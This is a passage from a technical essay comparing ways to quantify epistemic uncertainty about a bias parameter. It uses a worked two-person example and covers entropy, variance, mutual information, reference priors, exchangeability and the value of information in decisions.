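The revision did not settle the matter. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) again list the uniform as the maximum of epistemic uncertainty, alongside both versions of A3. The second paper studies variance-based measures and shares its main title with the 2023 paper. Variance satisfies strict A3, since Var(θ′) = Var(θ) + E[Z²], so it cannot satisfy A2.

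Bülte and colleagues extended the axioms to regression, where the outcome is a number on a continuous scale, and used variance to define which of two distributions is more spread out. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* objects that this definition nearly guarantees that variance will satisfy the axioms. The definition also fails for Cauchy distributions, which have no variance even though some are clearly more concentrated than others.

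The QUEST paper's own measure is the volume of the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability. The average of this volume over all shares is a linear function of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, applied to probability density instead of income. A uniform posterior corresponds to perfect equality and gets the highest value, while Omar's posterior gets zero. The paper requires uncertainty to rise with "spread", which for Omar and Ruth means how thinly the probability covers the range, however far apart the covered values lie, and cannot mean a mean-preserving spread.

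| Measure | Highest for the uniform (A2) | Rises with a mean-preserving spread (A3) | Unchanged by a shift (A5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential entropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Volume | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual information | No | Strictly | No |
| Variance | No | Strictly | Yes |
| Expected pairwise divergence | No | Weakly | No |
| Average distance from the median | No | Weakly | Yes |

Alamri and colleagues doubt that we should start from axioms. They first choose what to predict and the loss that scores the prediction, then derive the measure of uncertainty from those choices. On this view, the axioms constrain modelling choices, and someone who insists on A5 has in effect chosen squared error.

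A2 also fits a particular task, in which Ruth and Omar state a probability density for the bias and their loss is the negative logarithm of the density at the true value. If they report their actual posteriors, their expected loss is the differential entropy, which is highest for Ruth. If they instead have to name a single value for the bias and their loss is the squared error, the lowest expected loss they can achieve is the variance, which is highest for Omar. So even when the task is to predict the parameter, a uniform posterior is the worst one to have only under some losses.

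### Weight of evidence and resilience

A better argument for calling Ruth more ignorant does not need the principle of indifference. In the earlier example, the dial has a thousand equally likely settings. If Ruth learns that the dial is at one of its two ends, she gives each end a probability of one half, which is Omar's posterior. Omar therefore has all of Ruth's information and one more fact, so if ignorance is a lack of evidence, he cannot be more ignorant than she is.

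In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes held that new relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but always adds to what he called the weight of the argument. Weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points.

Karl Popper used the same idea to object to measuring belief by probability alone, and called his objection the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone has tossed a coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is one half. After a million tosses with almost exactly half of them heads, it is still one half, even though we have learned a great deal about the coin.

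One answer uses Brian Skyrms's notion of resilience. A probability is resilient if further evidence would hardly change it. If Ruth sees green on her first press of the button, her probability of green rises from one half to two thirds. After a million presses, exactly half of them green, one more green light raises it by only about half a millionth. James Joyce argues in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that as evidence accumulates, a person's beliefs about the objective chance usually concentrate, which makes the forecast more stable.

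The fact about the dial adds to the weight of Omar's evidence, but it leaves him with the least resilient forecast possible, because one press will move it to zero or one. Ruth is more ignorant than Omar if we measure ignorance by lack of weight, but Omar is more uncertain if we measure uncertainty by lack of resilience. Resilience therefore supports the output-space measures here, although philosophers introduced it to make sense of weight.

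Entropy does not measure the weight of evidence either. Suppose someone is 98% sure that the dial is at its top setting and spreads the other 2% evenly over the remaining 999 settings. The entropy of this belief is 0.34 bits. A reliable mechanic then reports that the dial is not at the top. The person now has more evidence, but the entropy has risen to almost ten bits.

No function of the posterior can measure weight in every case, since people with very different evidence can hold the same posterior. A visitor to the factory who had watched workers set each dial by a fair lottery would have a uniform posterior because of that evidence. Ruth has the same posterior because she knows nothing. Differential entropy, variance and mutual information would therefore be the same for both of them.

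Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their conclusion, where they report the view that a uniform distribution is unsuitable for expressing complete ignorance. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, goes further and says that a uniform distribution indicates indecision more than ignorance. Someone who is ignorant could not conclude that all outcomes are equally likely, because that is an informed statement. Wimmer still criticises mutual information for not being maximised by the uniform distribution, because this challenges a well-justified Bayesian principle. But if a uniform posterior does not express ignorance, A2 loses most of its support.

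### Sets of probabilities

One response is to represent ignorance with a credal set instead of a single distribution. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a person regards as admissible, without weighting any as more likely than the others. This lets us represent the visitor to the factory and Ruth differently. For the next light, the visitor can give green a probability of exactly one half, while Ruth, if she is truly ignorant, can admit every probability from zero to one.

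Non-specificity measures how much such a set leaves open. It builds on Ralph Hartley's measure, the logarithm of the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose the admissible probabilities of green run from l to u. Green then has a probability of at least l and red at least 1−u, while the remaining u−l is not assigned to either colour. Hartley's measure for two possibilities is log 2, or one bit, which is weighted by this remainder to give a non-specificity of u−l bits. It is zero for the visitor, half a bit for someone who admits the values from 0.25 to 0.75, and one bit for Ruth.

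Machine-learning researchers have begun to use the idea. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks whose predictions correspond to credal sets and includes non-specificity in a score for comparing different kinds of classifier. A Bayesian model produces a collection of separate predictions, and Manchingal also considers their convex closure, which adds every mixture of them.

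That step removes the difference between Ruth and Omar. Omar admits only the probabilities 0 and 1 for green, but mixing them gives every value in between, so his closed convex set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, the same as Ruth's. The non-specificity is one bit for both. A credal set of this kind still distinguishes Ruth from the visitor, which no measure of a single posterior can do.

Adding the mixtures seems harmless if we look at one bet at a time. The expected payoff of a bet on the next light is linear in the probability of green, so its best and worst values lie at the ends of the interval. Every such bet therefore has the same best and worst expected payoff under Omar's two points as under Ruth's whole interval.

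With three options, the difference can reappear. Suppose a bet on green and a bet on red each pay 1 if the light is that colour, and a safe option always pays 0.6. One rule, associated with Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one admissible probability. The safe option is best when the probability of green is between 0.4 and 0.6, so Ruth may take it. If Omar's set contains only 0 and 1, he may not, because under each of those probabilities one of the bets is certain to pay 1. That is poor advice for someone who has no idea which colour will come up, since either bet would be worth only 0.5 to him if he gave the colours equal weight. Adding the mixtures to Omar's set permits the safe option again but makes his set identical to Ruth's.

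## The same machine on another scale, and with many presses

Ruth has the highest differential entropy because her posterior is flat, but it is flat only when we describe the machine by θ. Suppose the factory prints a different number on the dial:

φ = (2/π) arcsin √θ

This φ is a label for the bias, unrelated to the convex function φ in the proofs about losses. It also runs from 0 to 1, and every bias has exactly one φ. A bias of 0.5 still has a φ of 0.5, but a bias of 0.25 has a φ of 1/3 and a bias of 0.75 has a φ of 2/3. The new scale stretches the ends of the range and squeezes the middle.

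Ruth believes exactly what she believed before, but on the φ scale her density is (π/2) sin(πφ), which is a hump. The U-shaped Beta(1/2, 1/2) becomes flat. A change of scale adds the average logarithm of the stretching factor to the differential entropy:

h(φ) = h(θ) + E[ log |dφ/dθ| ], where dφ/dθ = 1 / [ π √(θ(1−θ)) ]

For Ruth, log θ and log(1−θ) both average −1, so h(φ) = 0 − log π + 1 = −0.145 nats. For Beta(1/2, 1/2), h(φ) is exactly 0. The table adds the log odds, log[θ/(1−θ)], a third scale that statisticians often use.

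| Posterior | Entropy on θ (nats) | Entropy on φ (nats) | Entropy on log odds (nats) | Mutual information, one press (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Ruth) | 0 | −0.145 | 2 | 0.279 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | −0.242 | 0 | 2.531 | 0.443 |
| Beta(5, 5) | −0.481 | −0.880 | 1.011 | 0.069 |

Ruth ranks first on θ and second on the other two scales. Measured on the log odds, the differential entropy of Beta(a, a) keeps rising as a shrinks towards zero, so it ranks the whole symmetric family in the same order as mutual information.

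Mutual information is the same on every scale. It equals h(θ) − E[h(θ|Y)], and changing the scale adds the same amount to both terms, because Ruth's possible posteriors after the press average out to her distribution before it.

Volume depends on the scale too. Whether the mechanic told Ruth "the middle half" or "the outer quarters", the values of θ that remained had the same total length. On the φ scale, the middle half has length 1/3 and the outer quarters together have length 2/3.

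Any posterior with a positive density throughout the range is flat on some scale, which we can construct by relabelling each bias with the probability that the posterior gives to smaller biases. On the scale built this way from Beta(5, 5), that posterior has the highest possible differential entropy, although its holder has seen eight presses. So we can't say how many settings are still plausible until we choose a scale, or equivalently a reference measure that gives a weight to each stretch of the range. If the dial really has a thousand stops, their spacing determines the scale. Ruth's posterior has more entropy than Beta(1/2, 1/2) if the stops are evenly spaced in θ, as before, but less if they are evenly spaced in φ (9.8 bits against 10.0).

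Variance also changes with the scale. On the θ scale, the gap between biases of 0.49 and 0.51 equals the gap between 0 and 0.02, but on the φ scale the second gap is about seven times as wide as the first. Using θ is easier to justify for variance, though, because θ is the predicted probability, and squared error on the outcome leads to the variance of θ alone.

### Attempts to fix the scale

One reply is to let the machine's own behaviour pick the scale. Fisher information measures how sharply the predictions respond to a small change in the parameter. It is the expected square of the slope of log p(y|θ). For one press the slope is 1/θ if the light is green and −1/(1−θ) if it is red, so

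i(θ) = θ · 1/θ² + (1−θ) · 1/(1−θ)² = 1 / [ θ(1−θ) ]

This is again due to the curvature of the logarithmic loss. A small change in the bias is hard to detect near θ = 0.5 but easy to detect near 0 or 1. On the φ scale, Fisher information is π² everywhere, so equal steps are equally detectable.

Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 that the prior for a parameter should have a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For the machine this gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the rule leads to the same beliefs whatever scale we start from. If the rule identifies complete ignorance, then the most ignorant person is the one who holds Beta(1/2, 1/2), not Ruth.

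Jeffreys's rule still depends on the experiment. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, compares two ways of testing such a machine. If the number of presses is fixed in advance, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the presses continue until a fixed number of green lights has appeared, it gives a density proportional to θ^(−1) (1−θ)^(−1/2), which rises so steeply near zero that its integral is infinite. A machine that rarely shows green needs many more presses before the second experiment ends, so that experiment gives more information about small biases. But it would be strange if a person's ignorance of a machine depended on when somebody plans to stop pressing. Bernardo accepts this and says that such priors serve as an agreed standard for reporting results, not as descriptions of anyone's beliefs.

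Another way to fix the scale problem is to measure entropy relative to a reference density m, as −E[ log( p(θ)/m(θ) ) ]. This is the same on every scale, because changing the scale multiplies p and m by the same factor. It is zero when p = m and negative otherwise. A uniform m in θ gives the θ column of the table, and Jeffreys's prior gives the φ column. We therefore have to choose m instead of a scale, and that choice defines which beliefs count as the most ignorant, namely those described by m.

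Alamri and colleagues remark that adding to a loss a term that depends only on what turns out to be true changes the entropy but not the regret, which is the extra loss from reporting something other than one's beliefs. This helps to explain why the same choice never arises for mutual information. When the task is to state a density for the bias, the expected loss is the differential entropy. Switching from θ to φ adds a term that depends only on the true bias, so the entropy changes. Mutual information does not change, because it is an average regret, the average extra loss from still reporting the old density after observing the light.

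One can also count only the settings that data could tell apart. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) measure the length of the parameter range in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical error in estimating the bias from the data. For n presses the length is π√n, which is about 3 for one press and 31 for a hundred. They mention John Kerrich, who flipped a coin 10,000 times. His flips would give a length of 314, which is too short to separate all thousand stops on the dial.

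This is the most convincing reply, because a difference that no experiment can reveal should hardly count as something left to find out. But accepting it means giving up a pure parameter-space measure, because the number of distinguishable settings depends on the predictions and on how many outcomes someone will see.

### From one press to many

We have so far applied mutual information to one press, but its definition also allows several. Suppose Ruth and Omar will press the button n times. How much would they learn about the bias from the whole run?

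Let K be the number of green lights. Once we know K, the order of the colours tells us nothing more about θ, so we need only I(K;θ) = H(K) − E[H(K|θ)]. Under Ruth's uniform posterior, the probability of exactly k greens is

C(n,k) ∫ θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) dθ = 1/(n+1)

where C(n,k) is the number of orders in which k greens can occur. Every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so H(K) = ln(n+1).

For a known bias, the entropy of the full sequence is n times the entropy of one press, which averages n/2 nats for Ruth. The same entropy is also the entropy of the count plus the entropy of the order given the count. All C(n,k) orders are equally likely, so the order contributes ln C(n,k). Subtracting the order's average share from n/2 leaves the average entropy of the count, and therefore

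I(K;θ) = ln(n+1) − n/2 + (1/(n+1)) Σ ln C(n,k)

in nats, with the sum running over k from 0 to n. Omar learns everything from the first press, so his information stays at one bit. The table, in bits, also includes Beta(1/2, 1/2).

| Presses | Uniform (Ruth) | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Two-point (Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1 |
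| 6 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1 |

Ruth overtakes Omar at the seventh press, and the holder of Beta(1/2, 1/2) overtakes him at the fourth. Every posterior with a density eventually overtakes him, because no finite number of presses can determine a real number exactly.

The same figures measure the extra surprise expected from forecasting without knowing the bias. If Ruth forecasts each light in turn, updating after each press, her expected surprise exceeds that of someone who knows θ by 0.279 bits on the first press, 0.197 on the second and 0.153 on the third. Omar's extra surprise is one bit on the first press and zero afterwards. Which of them has the larger total extra surprise depends on how many presses they forecast.

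With two presses, Ruth is also no longer tied with the posterior that has half its probability on 0.2 and half on 0.8. Her information is 0.476 bits, and the two-point posterior's is 0.461 bits. The two-point posterior's information can never exceed one bit, however many presses there are.

Other output-space measures do not reverse their ranking of Ruth and Omar as the number of presses grows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biases is n times as large for n independent presses as for one, so the expected pairwise divergence is n/2 nats for Ruth and remains infinite for Omar. If the task is to predict the proportion of greens under squared-error loss, the disagreement is Var(θ) for every n, which is larger for Omar. The crossover at seven presses occurs because mutual information includes only the information each press adds to the earlier ones.

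### Half the logarithm of n

For long runs there is a simple approximation. After n presses, Ruth's posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/[n i(θ)], where θ is the true bias. The differential entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ ln(2πe v). Subtracting the average of this from the entropy she started with gives

I ≈ ½ ln n − ½ ln(2πe) + h(θ) + ½ E[ ln i(θ) ]

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron established this result in 1990 under conditions that make the posterior approximately normal. For Ruth, the last term is 1, so the formula gives ½ ln n − 0.419 nats. At a hundred presses, the formula gives 2.72 bits, compared with an exact value of 2.74 bits.

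Half the logarithm of n appears because the extra cost of the nth forecast shrinks roughly like 1/(2n) nats, and those costs add up to half a logarithm. This part is the same for every posterior with a density. What separates one such posterior from another is the sum of the last two terms. Changing the scale moves h(θ) and the Fisher-information term by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum stays fixed. On the φ scale, where Fisher information is constant, the formula becomes

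I ≈ ½ ln n − 0.274 + h(φ)

In the long run, then, mutual information ranks posteriors by their differential entropy on the φ scale. A parameter-space measure therefore gives the same ranking as an output-space measure over a long run of outputs. This ranking differs from the one given by the differential entropy of θ, which put Ruth's uniform posterior first. More presses reverse the order of Ruth and Omar, but Beta(1/2, 1/2) stays ahead of Ruth, by 0.145 nats in the long run.

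The formula does not apply to Omar, whose distribution has no density. For a parameter with finitely many values, the information in the long run equals the parameter's ordinary entropy, because nothing remains to learn once the data have identified the right value. On the dial with a thousand stops, that is nearly ten bits for Ruth and one for Omar. It takes a very long run to get there. With stops 0.001 apart in θ, the typical error near the middle is still a full stop after 250,000 presses.

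### Priors that maximise information

Statisticians had connected these ideas long before machine-learning researchers debated them. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the parameter, which is the mutual information. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) states that the sharper the prior, the less information one should expect from the data.

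In 1979 José Bernardo held the experiment fixed and looked for the prior under which there is most to learn, instead of comparing experiments under one prior. He defined the missing information about a parameter as the information that unlimited repetitions of the experiment would supply, and called the prior that maximises it the reference prior. For a continuous parameter the missing information is infinite, so the formal definition compares priors by the difference in their information as the repetitions continue. For the machine with a fixed number of presses, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. For a parameter with finitely many values it is the uniform prior, so Ruth's posterior does maximise the missing information if the stops on the dial are real.

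The result is the same whether one repetition means one press or ten, because repeating a ten-press experiment k times means 10k presses. Bernardo justifies this by saying that information is additive, which cannot be right, since two presses give Omar one bit, not two. The maximising prior also doesn't depend much on the logarithm. According to *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023), Jeffreys's prior also maximises the long-run value of a wider family of information measures, under certain regularity conditions.

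We let the number of repetitions go to infinity because, with few observations, the prior that maximises expected information looks nothing like ignorance. Berger, Bernardo and Mendoza (1989), in *On priors that maximize expected information*, proved that this prior may put all its probability on a few separate points. For a single press, it is exactly Omar's posterior, and Mattingly and colleagues make the same point with a coin.

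Omar loses this distinction once there are two presses. Farsad, Chuang and colleagues (2020) computed the most informative distributions for a mathematically identical problem in *Capacities and Optimal Input Distributions for Particle-Intensity Channels*. In their problem, a sender chooses a release probability and a receiver counts particles. With two trials, the most informative distribution gains a third point at 0.5. The exact solution puts probability 2/17 there and 15/34 on each end, and carries 1.087 bits. The middle point gains probability as the number of trials grows, then splits in two at five trials.

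Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Binomial Channel* that for every n there is only one best distribution, which is discrete and symmetric and gives some probability to 0 and 1. Its number of points grows at least about as fast as √(n log log n) and is at most of order n/2. As n grows, the information it carries approaches ½ ln(nπ/2e). Beta(1/2, 1/2) approaches the same value, so a smooth prior eventually does almost as well as the best discrete one.

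Bernardo and Mattingly's group disagree about whether to take the infinite limit. Bernardo considers it essential to the definition, since only unlimited data would reveal all that is missing. Mattingly and colleagues reply that nobody ever has unlimited data. They prefer the discrete prior for the data one will actually have, because it ignores distinctions too fine for the experiment to detect. Their argument is persuasive for choosing a prior when a model has many parameters that the data barely constrain. It works less well as an account of what someone believes, because a person who planned a second press would have to give up Omar's beliefs for the three-point ones, although nothing about the machine had changed.

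*Bayesian Predictive Densities Based on Latent Information Priors* (2010) studies priors that maximise the information later outcomes would add to those already observed, and links them to forecasts that guard against the worst case. These priors generally differ greatly from those that ignore the earlier data, so "the most uncertain belief" depends on the number of presses already seen as well as the number to come.

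### A posterior as a belief about sequences

Bruno de Finetti went further and doubted that θ should have a probability distribution at all. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) describes his view that the parameter is "metaphysical" and that probabilities belong only to things someone could observe. In our example, we can observe the red and green lights but not the bias.

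De Finetti started from beliefs about sequences of lights. Such beliefs are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many greens it contains, not on their order. His representation theorem shows that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about a sequence that could go on for ever forecasts exactly as if there were a hidden bias with some distribution over it. This can fail if the sequence has to end. If a bag holds one green ball and one red ball, and we draw both, the two orders are equally likely, so our beliefs are exchangeable, but no distribution over a bias would make the colours always differ.

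Ruth's uniform posterior is then shorthand for the belief that, in any run of n presses, every number of greens from 0 to n is equally likely. Omar's is shorthand for the belief that all the lights will match. Writing the posteriors in terms of θ, φ or the log odds doesn't change these beliefs about sequences. On this view, differential entropy depends on the scale because it measures a feature of the notation.

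The mutual information for one press survives the translation. The long-run proportion of greens reveals θ, so what the first press tells us about θ is what it tells us about all later presses:

I(Y₁;θ) = I(Y₁; Y₂, Y₃, …)

For Ruth, the first light and the rest of the sequence share 0.279 bits of information. For Omar, they share one bit. For someone certain that the machine is fair, they share none, because one light gives no information about another. We can therefore define epistemic uncertainty as this shared information, without referring to a parameter.

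We can recover the posterior from simulated sequences, using a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose Ruth simulates a long series of presses, drawing each light with her current chance of green, which is 1/2 for the first press and (k+1)/(n+2) after k greens in n presses. The proportion of greens settles to some value. If she repeats the simulation many times, these values have a uniform distribution, which is the posterior she started with. Omar's simulations all settle at 0 or 1, half of them at each.

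Fong and colleagues build a general method on this. They argue that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about the missing observations, since someone with all the observations could compute the parameter. Their method therefore needs no prior. It starts with a rule for forecasting the next observation, simulates the missing ones, computes the quantity of interest from the completed data, and repeats. The results form a distribution they call a martingale posterior. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is its present value, and a condition of this kind on the forecasts is enough to make the simulations converge. They test the method on ten draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. After a thousand simulated draws, the spread of the estimated means closely matches the usual posterior. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation*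 (2026) applies the same construction to sorting data into clusters.

De Finetti's view is less persuasive when the parameter is a physical fact that people could observe by other means, such as the position of the dial inside the machine. A mechanic could open the case and read the dial, and Ruth would learn nearly ten bits from that reading, however few lights she ever sees. The view is most persuasive when the parameters exist only as part of a forecasting method, as the weights of a neural network do.

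### Joint predictions

De Finetti's view implies that a forecast of one outcome leaves out most of what a person believes. Ruth, Omar and someone who is sure that the machine is fair agree about the next press, but not about whether the next two lights will match. For each of them, the chance of a match is 1/2 + 2 Var(θ), the same as the chance of a second green after a first, so you can calculate the variance of the posterior from a forecast for two presses. The chance of n greens in a row is E[θ^n]. Forecasts for runs of up to n presses therefore determine the first n moments of the posterior, and forecasts for runs of every length determine the whole posterior.

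In machine learning, according to Aldomà and colleagues, Ian Osband and others (2023) argued that ordinary predictions merge different sources of uncertainty into one distribution, and proposed networks that predict the labels of several inputs jointly. Such a network can represent that two labels will probably be wrong together, as Omar's two forecasts would be if he guessed the colour.

Aldomà and colleagues also call for a joint distribution, but theirs is over an input and its own label, p(x, y). They want a program to report whether a photograph is of a kind found in its training data. They call this domain uncertainty, and disagreement among models can miss it. Their argument about ensembles also applies here. Five equally weighted models can disagree by at most log 5, or 2.3 bits, however strange the input, and Omar's two possible machines can disagree by at most one bit. But p(x,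 y) would not distinguish Omar from Ruth, because their machine has no input. The distribution reduces to p(y), which is an even chance of green for both of them.

Ruth could also use a long run of presses as evidence before forecasting a single light. On average, unlimited presses would lower the entropy of that forecast by exactly her one-press mutual information, but the actual drop depends on the machine's true bias. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy, and warn that the error can be large.

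## Which measure fits which decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose that we choose the decision first and let it determine the measure. Someone has to take an action a without knowing some quantity z, which may be the next light or the bias itself. A loss ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each action for each value of z. The person's uncertainty about z is then the loss they expect from the best action available:

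U(z) = min_a E[ ℓ(a, z) ]

Morris DeGroot proposed this definition in 1962, and Philip Dawid took it up in a 1998 report. It implies that two people with identical beliefs should measure their uncertainty differently if they face different decisions.

Squared-error loss leads to the variance. If the action is to name a value for z, the expected loss is

E[ (a − z)² ] = Var(z) + (a − E[z])²

Naming the mean makes the second term zero, so the variance remains. Logarithmic loss leads to entropy. Here the action is to report a whole distribution q, and the loss is −log q(z). For someone whose actual belief is p, the expected loss is

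E[ −log q(z) ] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Reporting p itself makes the divergence zero, so only the entropy remains. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* adds the case of a person who must name the exact value of z and gains only if the answer is right. That person's uncertainty is one minus the probability of the most likely value.

U(z) does not separate ignorance of the bias from chance. For that we need the value of information, which is how much the expected loss of the best action falls if the person learns a given fact first. For learning θ it is

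V = min_a E[ ℓ(a, z) ] − E[ min_a E[ ℓ(a, z) | θ ] ]

| Task | Loss | Expected loss now | Value of learning θ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a number for the next light (green 1, red 0) | Squared error | Var(Y) | Var(θ) |
| Give probabilities for the next light | Logarithmic | H(Y) | I(Y;θ) |
| Name the bias | Squared error | Var(θ) | Var(θ) |
| Give a density for the bias | Logarithmic | h(θ) | Unlimited |

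The last entry is unlimited because someone who knew the bias could report an ever narrower density around it.

Because people can rarely look up θ, Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in U(z) from further data. This expected fall depends on the loss, how the person or program learns, and how the data are collected.

### Which measures have a decision behind them

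Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the value of learning the truth in some decision. They work with finitely many possibilities. A valid measure has to be zero under certainty and concave, which means that learning a fact never raises it on average. DeGroot notes that suitably regular functions with these two properties are also valid, so a measure that has them is usually valid even if nobody derived it from a decision.

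Counting the plausible settings passes this test. Suppose Ruth must name a set of dial settings, pay the logarithm of the set's size, and face ruin if the true setting is not in the set. She has to name all thousand settings, while Omar has to name only two. An engineer faces this kind of decision when a device must be safe for every setting it might have.

The expected pairwise divergence cannot be the value of learning the truth in any decision, because it can rise on average when someone gets more information, and that value cannot. Suppose someone gives probability 0.5 to a bias of 0.5, probability 0.15 to 0.9999 and probability 0.35 to 0.2. The pairwise divergence is 0.863 nats. They then learn from a reliable source whether the bias is exactly 0.5. If it is, the divergence falls to zero, and if not, it rises to 1.780 nats. The average is 0.890 nats, more than before. This can happen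 because pairwise divergence measures the loss from predicting with one plausible model picked at random, which is not the best action.

### Guessing the next light

Suppose Ruth, Omar and the holders of the two beta posteriors must each guess the next light and lose 1 if they are wrong. All of them give green an even chance, so each expects to lose 0.5. Anyone who learned the bias first would name the likelier colour and lose with probability

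min(θ, 1−θ) = 1/2 − |θ − 1/2|

The value of learning the bias is therefore the average of |θ − 1/2|. It is 0.5 for Omar, 1/π (about 0.318) for the holder of Beta(1/2, 1/2), 0.25 for Ruth and 0.123 for the holder of Beta(5, 5). Someone who minimises expected loss would pay at most these amounts for the information, though real people may pay more or less. The output-space measures put the four people in the same order.

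Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive the same measure for any number of outcomes. For each θ, it takes the probability of the most likely outcome under θ and subtracts the probability, also under θ, of the outcome that is most likely under the averaged prediction. It then averages these differences over θ. They knew of no earlier use of this measure in machine learning.

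The order does not depend on this particular loss. Take any decision whose cost depends only on the action and the next light. For a known bias, the expected loss of each action is

θ ℓ(a, green) + (1−θ) ℓ(a, red)

which is a straight line in θ. The lowest of several straight lines is a concave function, so a mean-preserving spread can only lower the average loss of someone who knows the bias. The loss of someone who doesn't know the bias stays the same, because it depends only on the mean. Omar's posterior is a mean-preserving spread of every other posterior with a mean of one half. So there is no bet on the next light in which Ruth has more to gain than Omar from learning the bias, whatever the stakes. This is a stronger argument for ranking Omar first than any single measure provides, but it covers only decisions about one press.

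### Naming the bias

Now suppose each person must name the bias and loses 1 unless the answer is within 0.05 of the truth. The best answer is the centre of the interval of length 0.1 that contains the most probability. For Ruth, every such interval has probability 0.10, so she succeeds with probability 0.10. The holder of Beta(1/2, 1/2) does best near an end, for example by naming 0.05, which succeeds if the bias is between 0 and 0.1. The probability of that is (2/π) arcsin √0.1, or 0.20. The holder of Beta(5, 5) names 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.24. Omar names 0 or 1 and succeeds with probability 0.50.

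Learning the bias first would remove the whole loss, so the chance of failing is also the value of learning it. At this tolerance it follows the order of differential entropy, with Ruth first and Omar last. Other tolerances give other orders:

| Tolerance | Uniform (Ruth) | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(5, 5) | Two-point (Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
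| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, the two beta posteriors swap ranks because the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2) rises without limit near 0 and 1, so a very short interval there holds a lot of probability. At 0.30, the order matches the one from mutual information, with Omar first. Giving an answer that may be off by 0.30 requires knowing little more than whether the machine favours green or red, which Omar doesn't know.

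So a parameter-space measure is not always the right one for a decision about the parameter. Ruth's many possibilities are worse than Omar's two distant ones when a near miss counts as a failure, but Omar's are worse when near misses add little or no loss, as with squared error or a wide tolerance.

The terms of the bet also determine which scale to use, which differential entropy leaves open. If the bet required an answer within 0.05 on the φ scale, Ruth would fail with probability 0.84 and the holder of Beta(1/2, 1/2) with probability 0.90, reversing their order.

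### Uncertainty that cannot change the choice

Lena thinks the bias of another machine is somewhere between 0.6 and 1, with every value equally likely. Karim thinks the bias of his machine is either 0.45 or 0.55, with equal probability. Lena is more uncertain than Karim by every measure in the original table of posteriors. Her mutual information is 0.068 bits, about nine times Karim's 0.007, and her variance is 0.013, compared with his 0.0025.

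If the task is to guess the next light, learning the bias is worth nothing to Lena. She guesses green now and would still guess green whatever the bias turned out to be, so her expected loss is 0.2 either way. Learning the bias first would reduce Karim's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.45, so the information is worth 0.05 to him. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is zero in cases like Lena's, even when the posterior is wide.

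A different bet reverses the result. Suppose a ticket costs 0.8 and pays 1 if the light is green. Lena's chance of green is 0.8, so she expects to break even if she buys. If she learned the bias first, she would buy only when it was above 0.8, and would gain 0.05 on average. Karim would not buy at that price under either bias he considers possible, so he would gain nothing from learning which is correct.

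Frankel and Kamenica analyse choices where the best action depends on whether a probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, news that moves a person's probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable because it changes the action. A move from 0.51 to 0.9 is almost the same change in belief, but it has no value because the action stays the same.

The same reasoning explains how Ruth could learn something true from the mechanic and still end up more uncertain. DeGroot measures the information in a message by how much the person gains from switching from the old action to the new one, judged by their new beliefs. This gain is never negative, even if the message raises the expected loss.

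Suppose Ruth must estimate the bias under squared error. Her best estimate is 0.5 before the mechanic speaks, and it stays 0.5 whether he says "middle half" or "outer quarters". Neither message therefore has any value to her, although "outer quarters" raises her variance from 0.083 to 0.146. If she must instead report a density under logarithmic loss, either message is worth log 2, or 0.693 nats, because she can double her density on the half that remains.

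### Paying for medical research

Health economists have used the value of information for decades to decide which research to fund. Karl Claxton argued in 1999 that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even when the difference between treatments is not statistically significant. Net benefit is the health gained, converted into money, minus the cost. On this view, wide intervals around a model's parameters don't matter unless some plausible values would change the choice.

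Suppose a new treatment's net benefit, compared with current care, is equally likely to be £100 or £900 per patient. The health service should adopt it in either case, so finding out which value is true is worth nothing. If the net benefit is equally likely to be −£20 or £40, the service should still adopt the treatment, because the average is £10. But perfect information would prevent a £20 loss half the time, so it is worth £10 per patient, even though the two possible values are much closer together.

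A real model has many parameters, and researchers want to know which of them to study. The expected value of partial perfect information answers this for one parameter ψ at a time. With NB(d) for the net benefit of option d, it is

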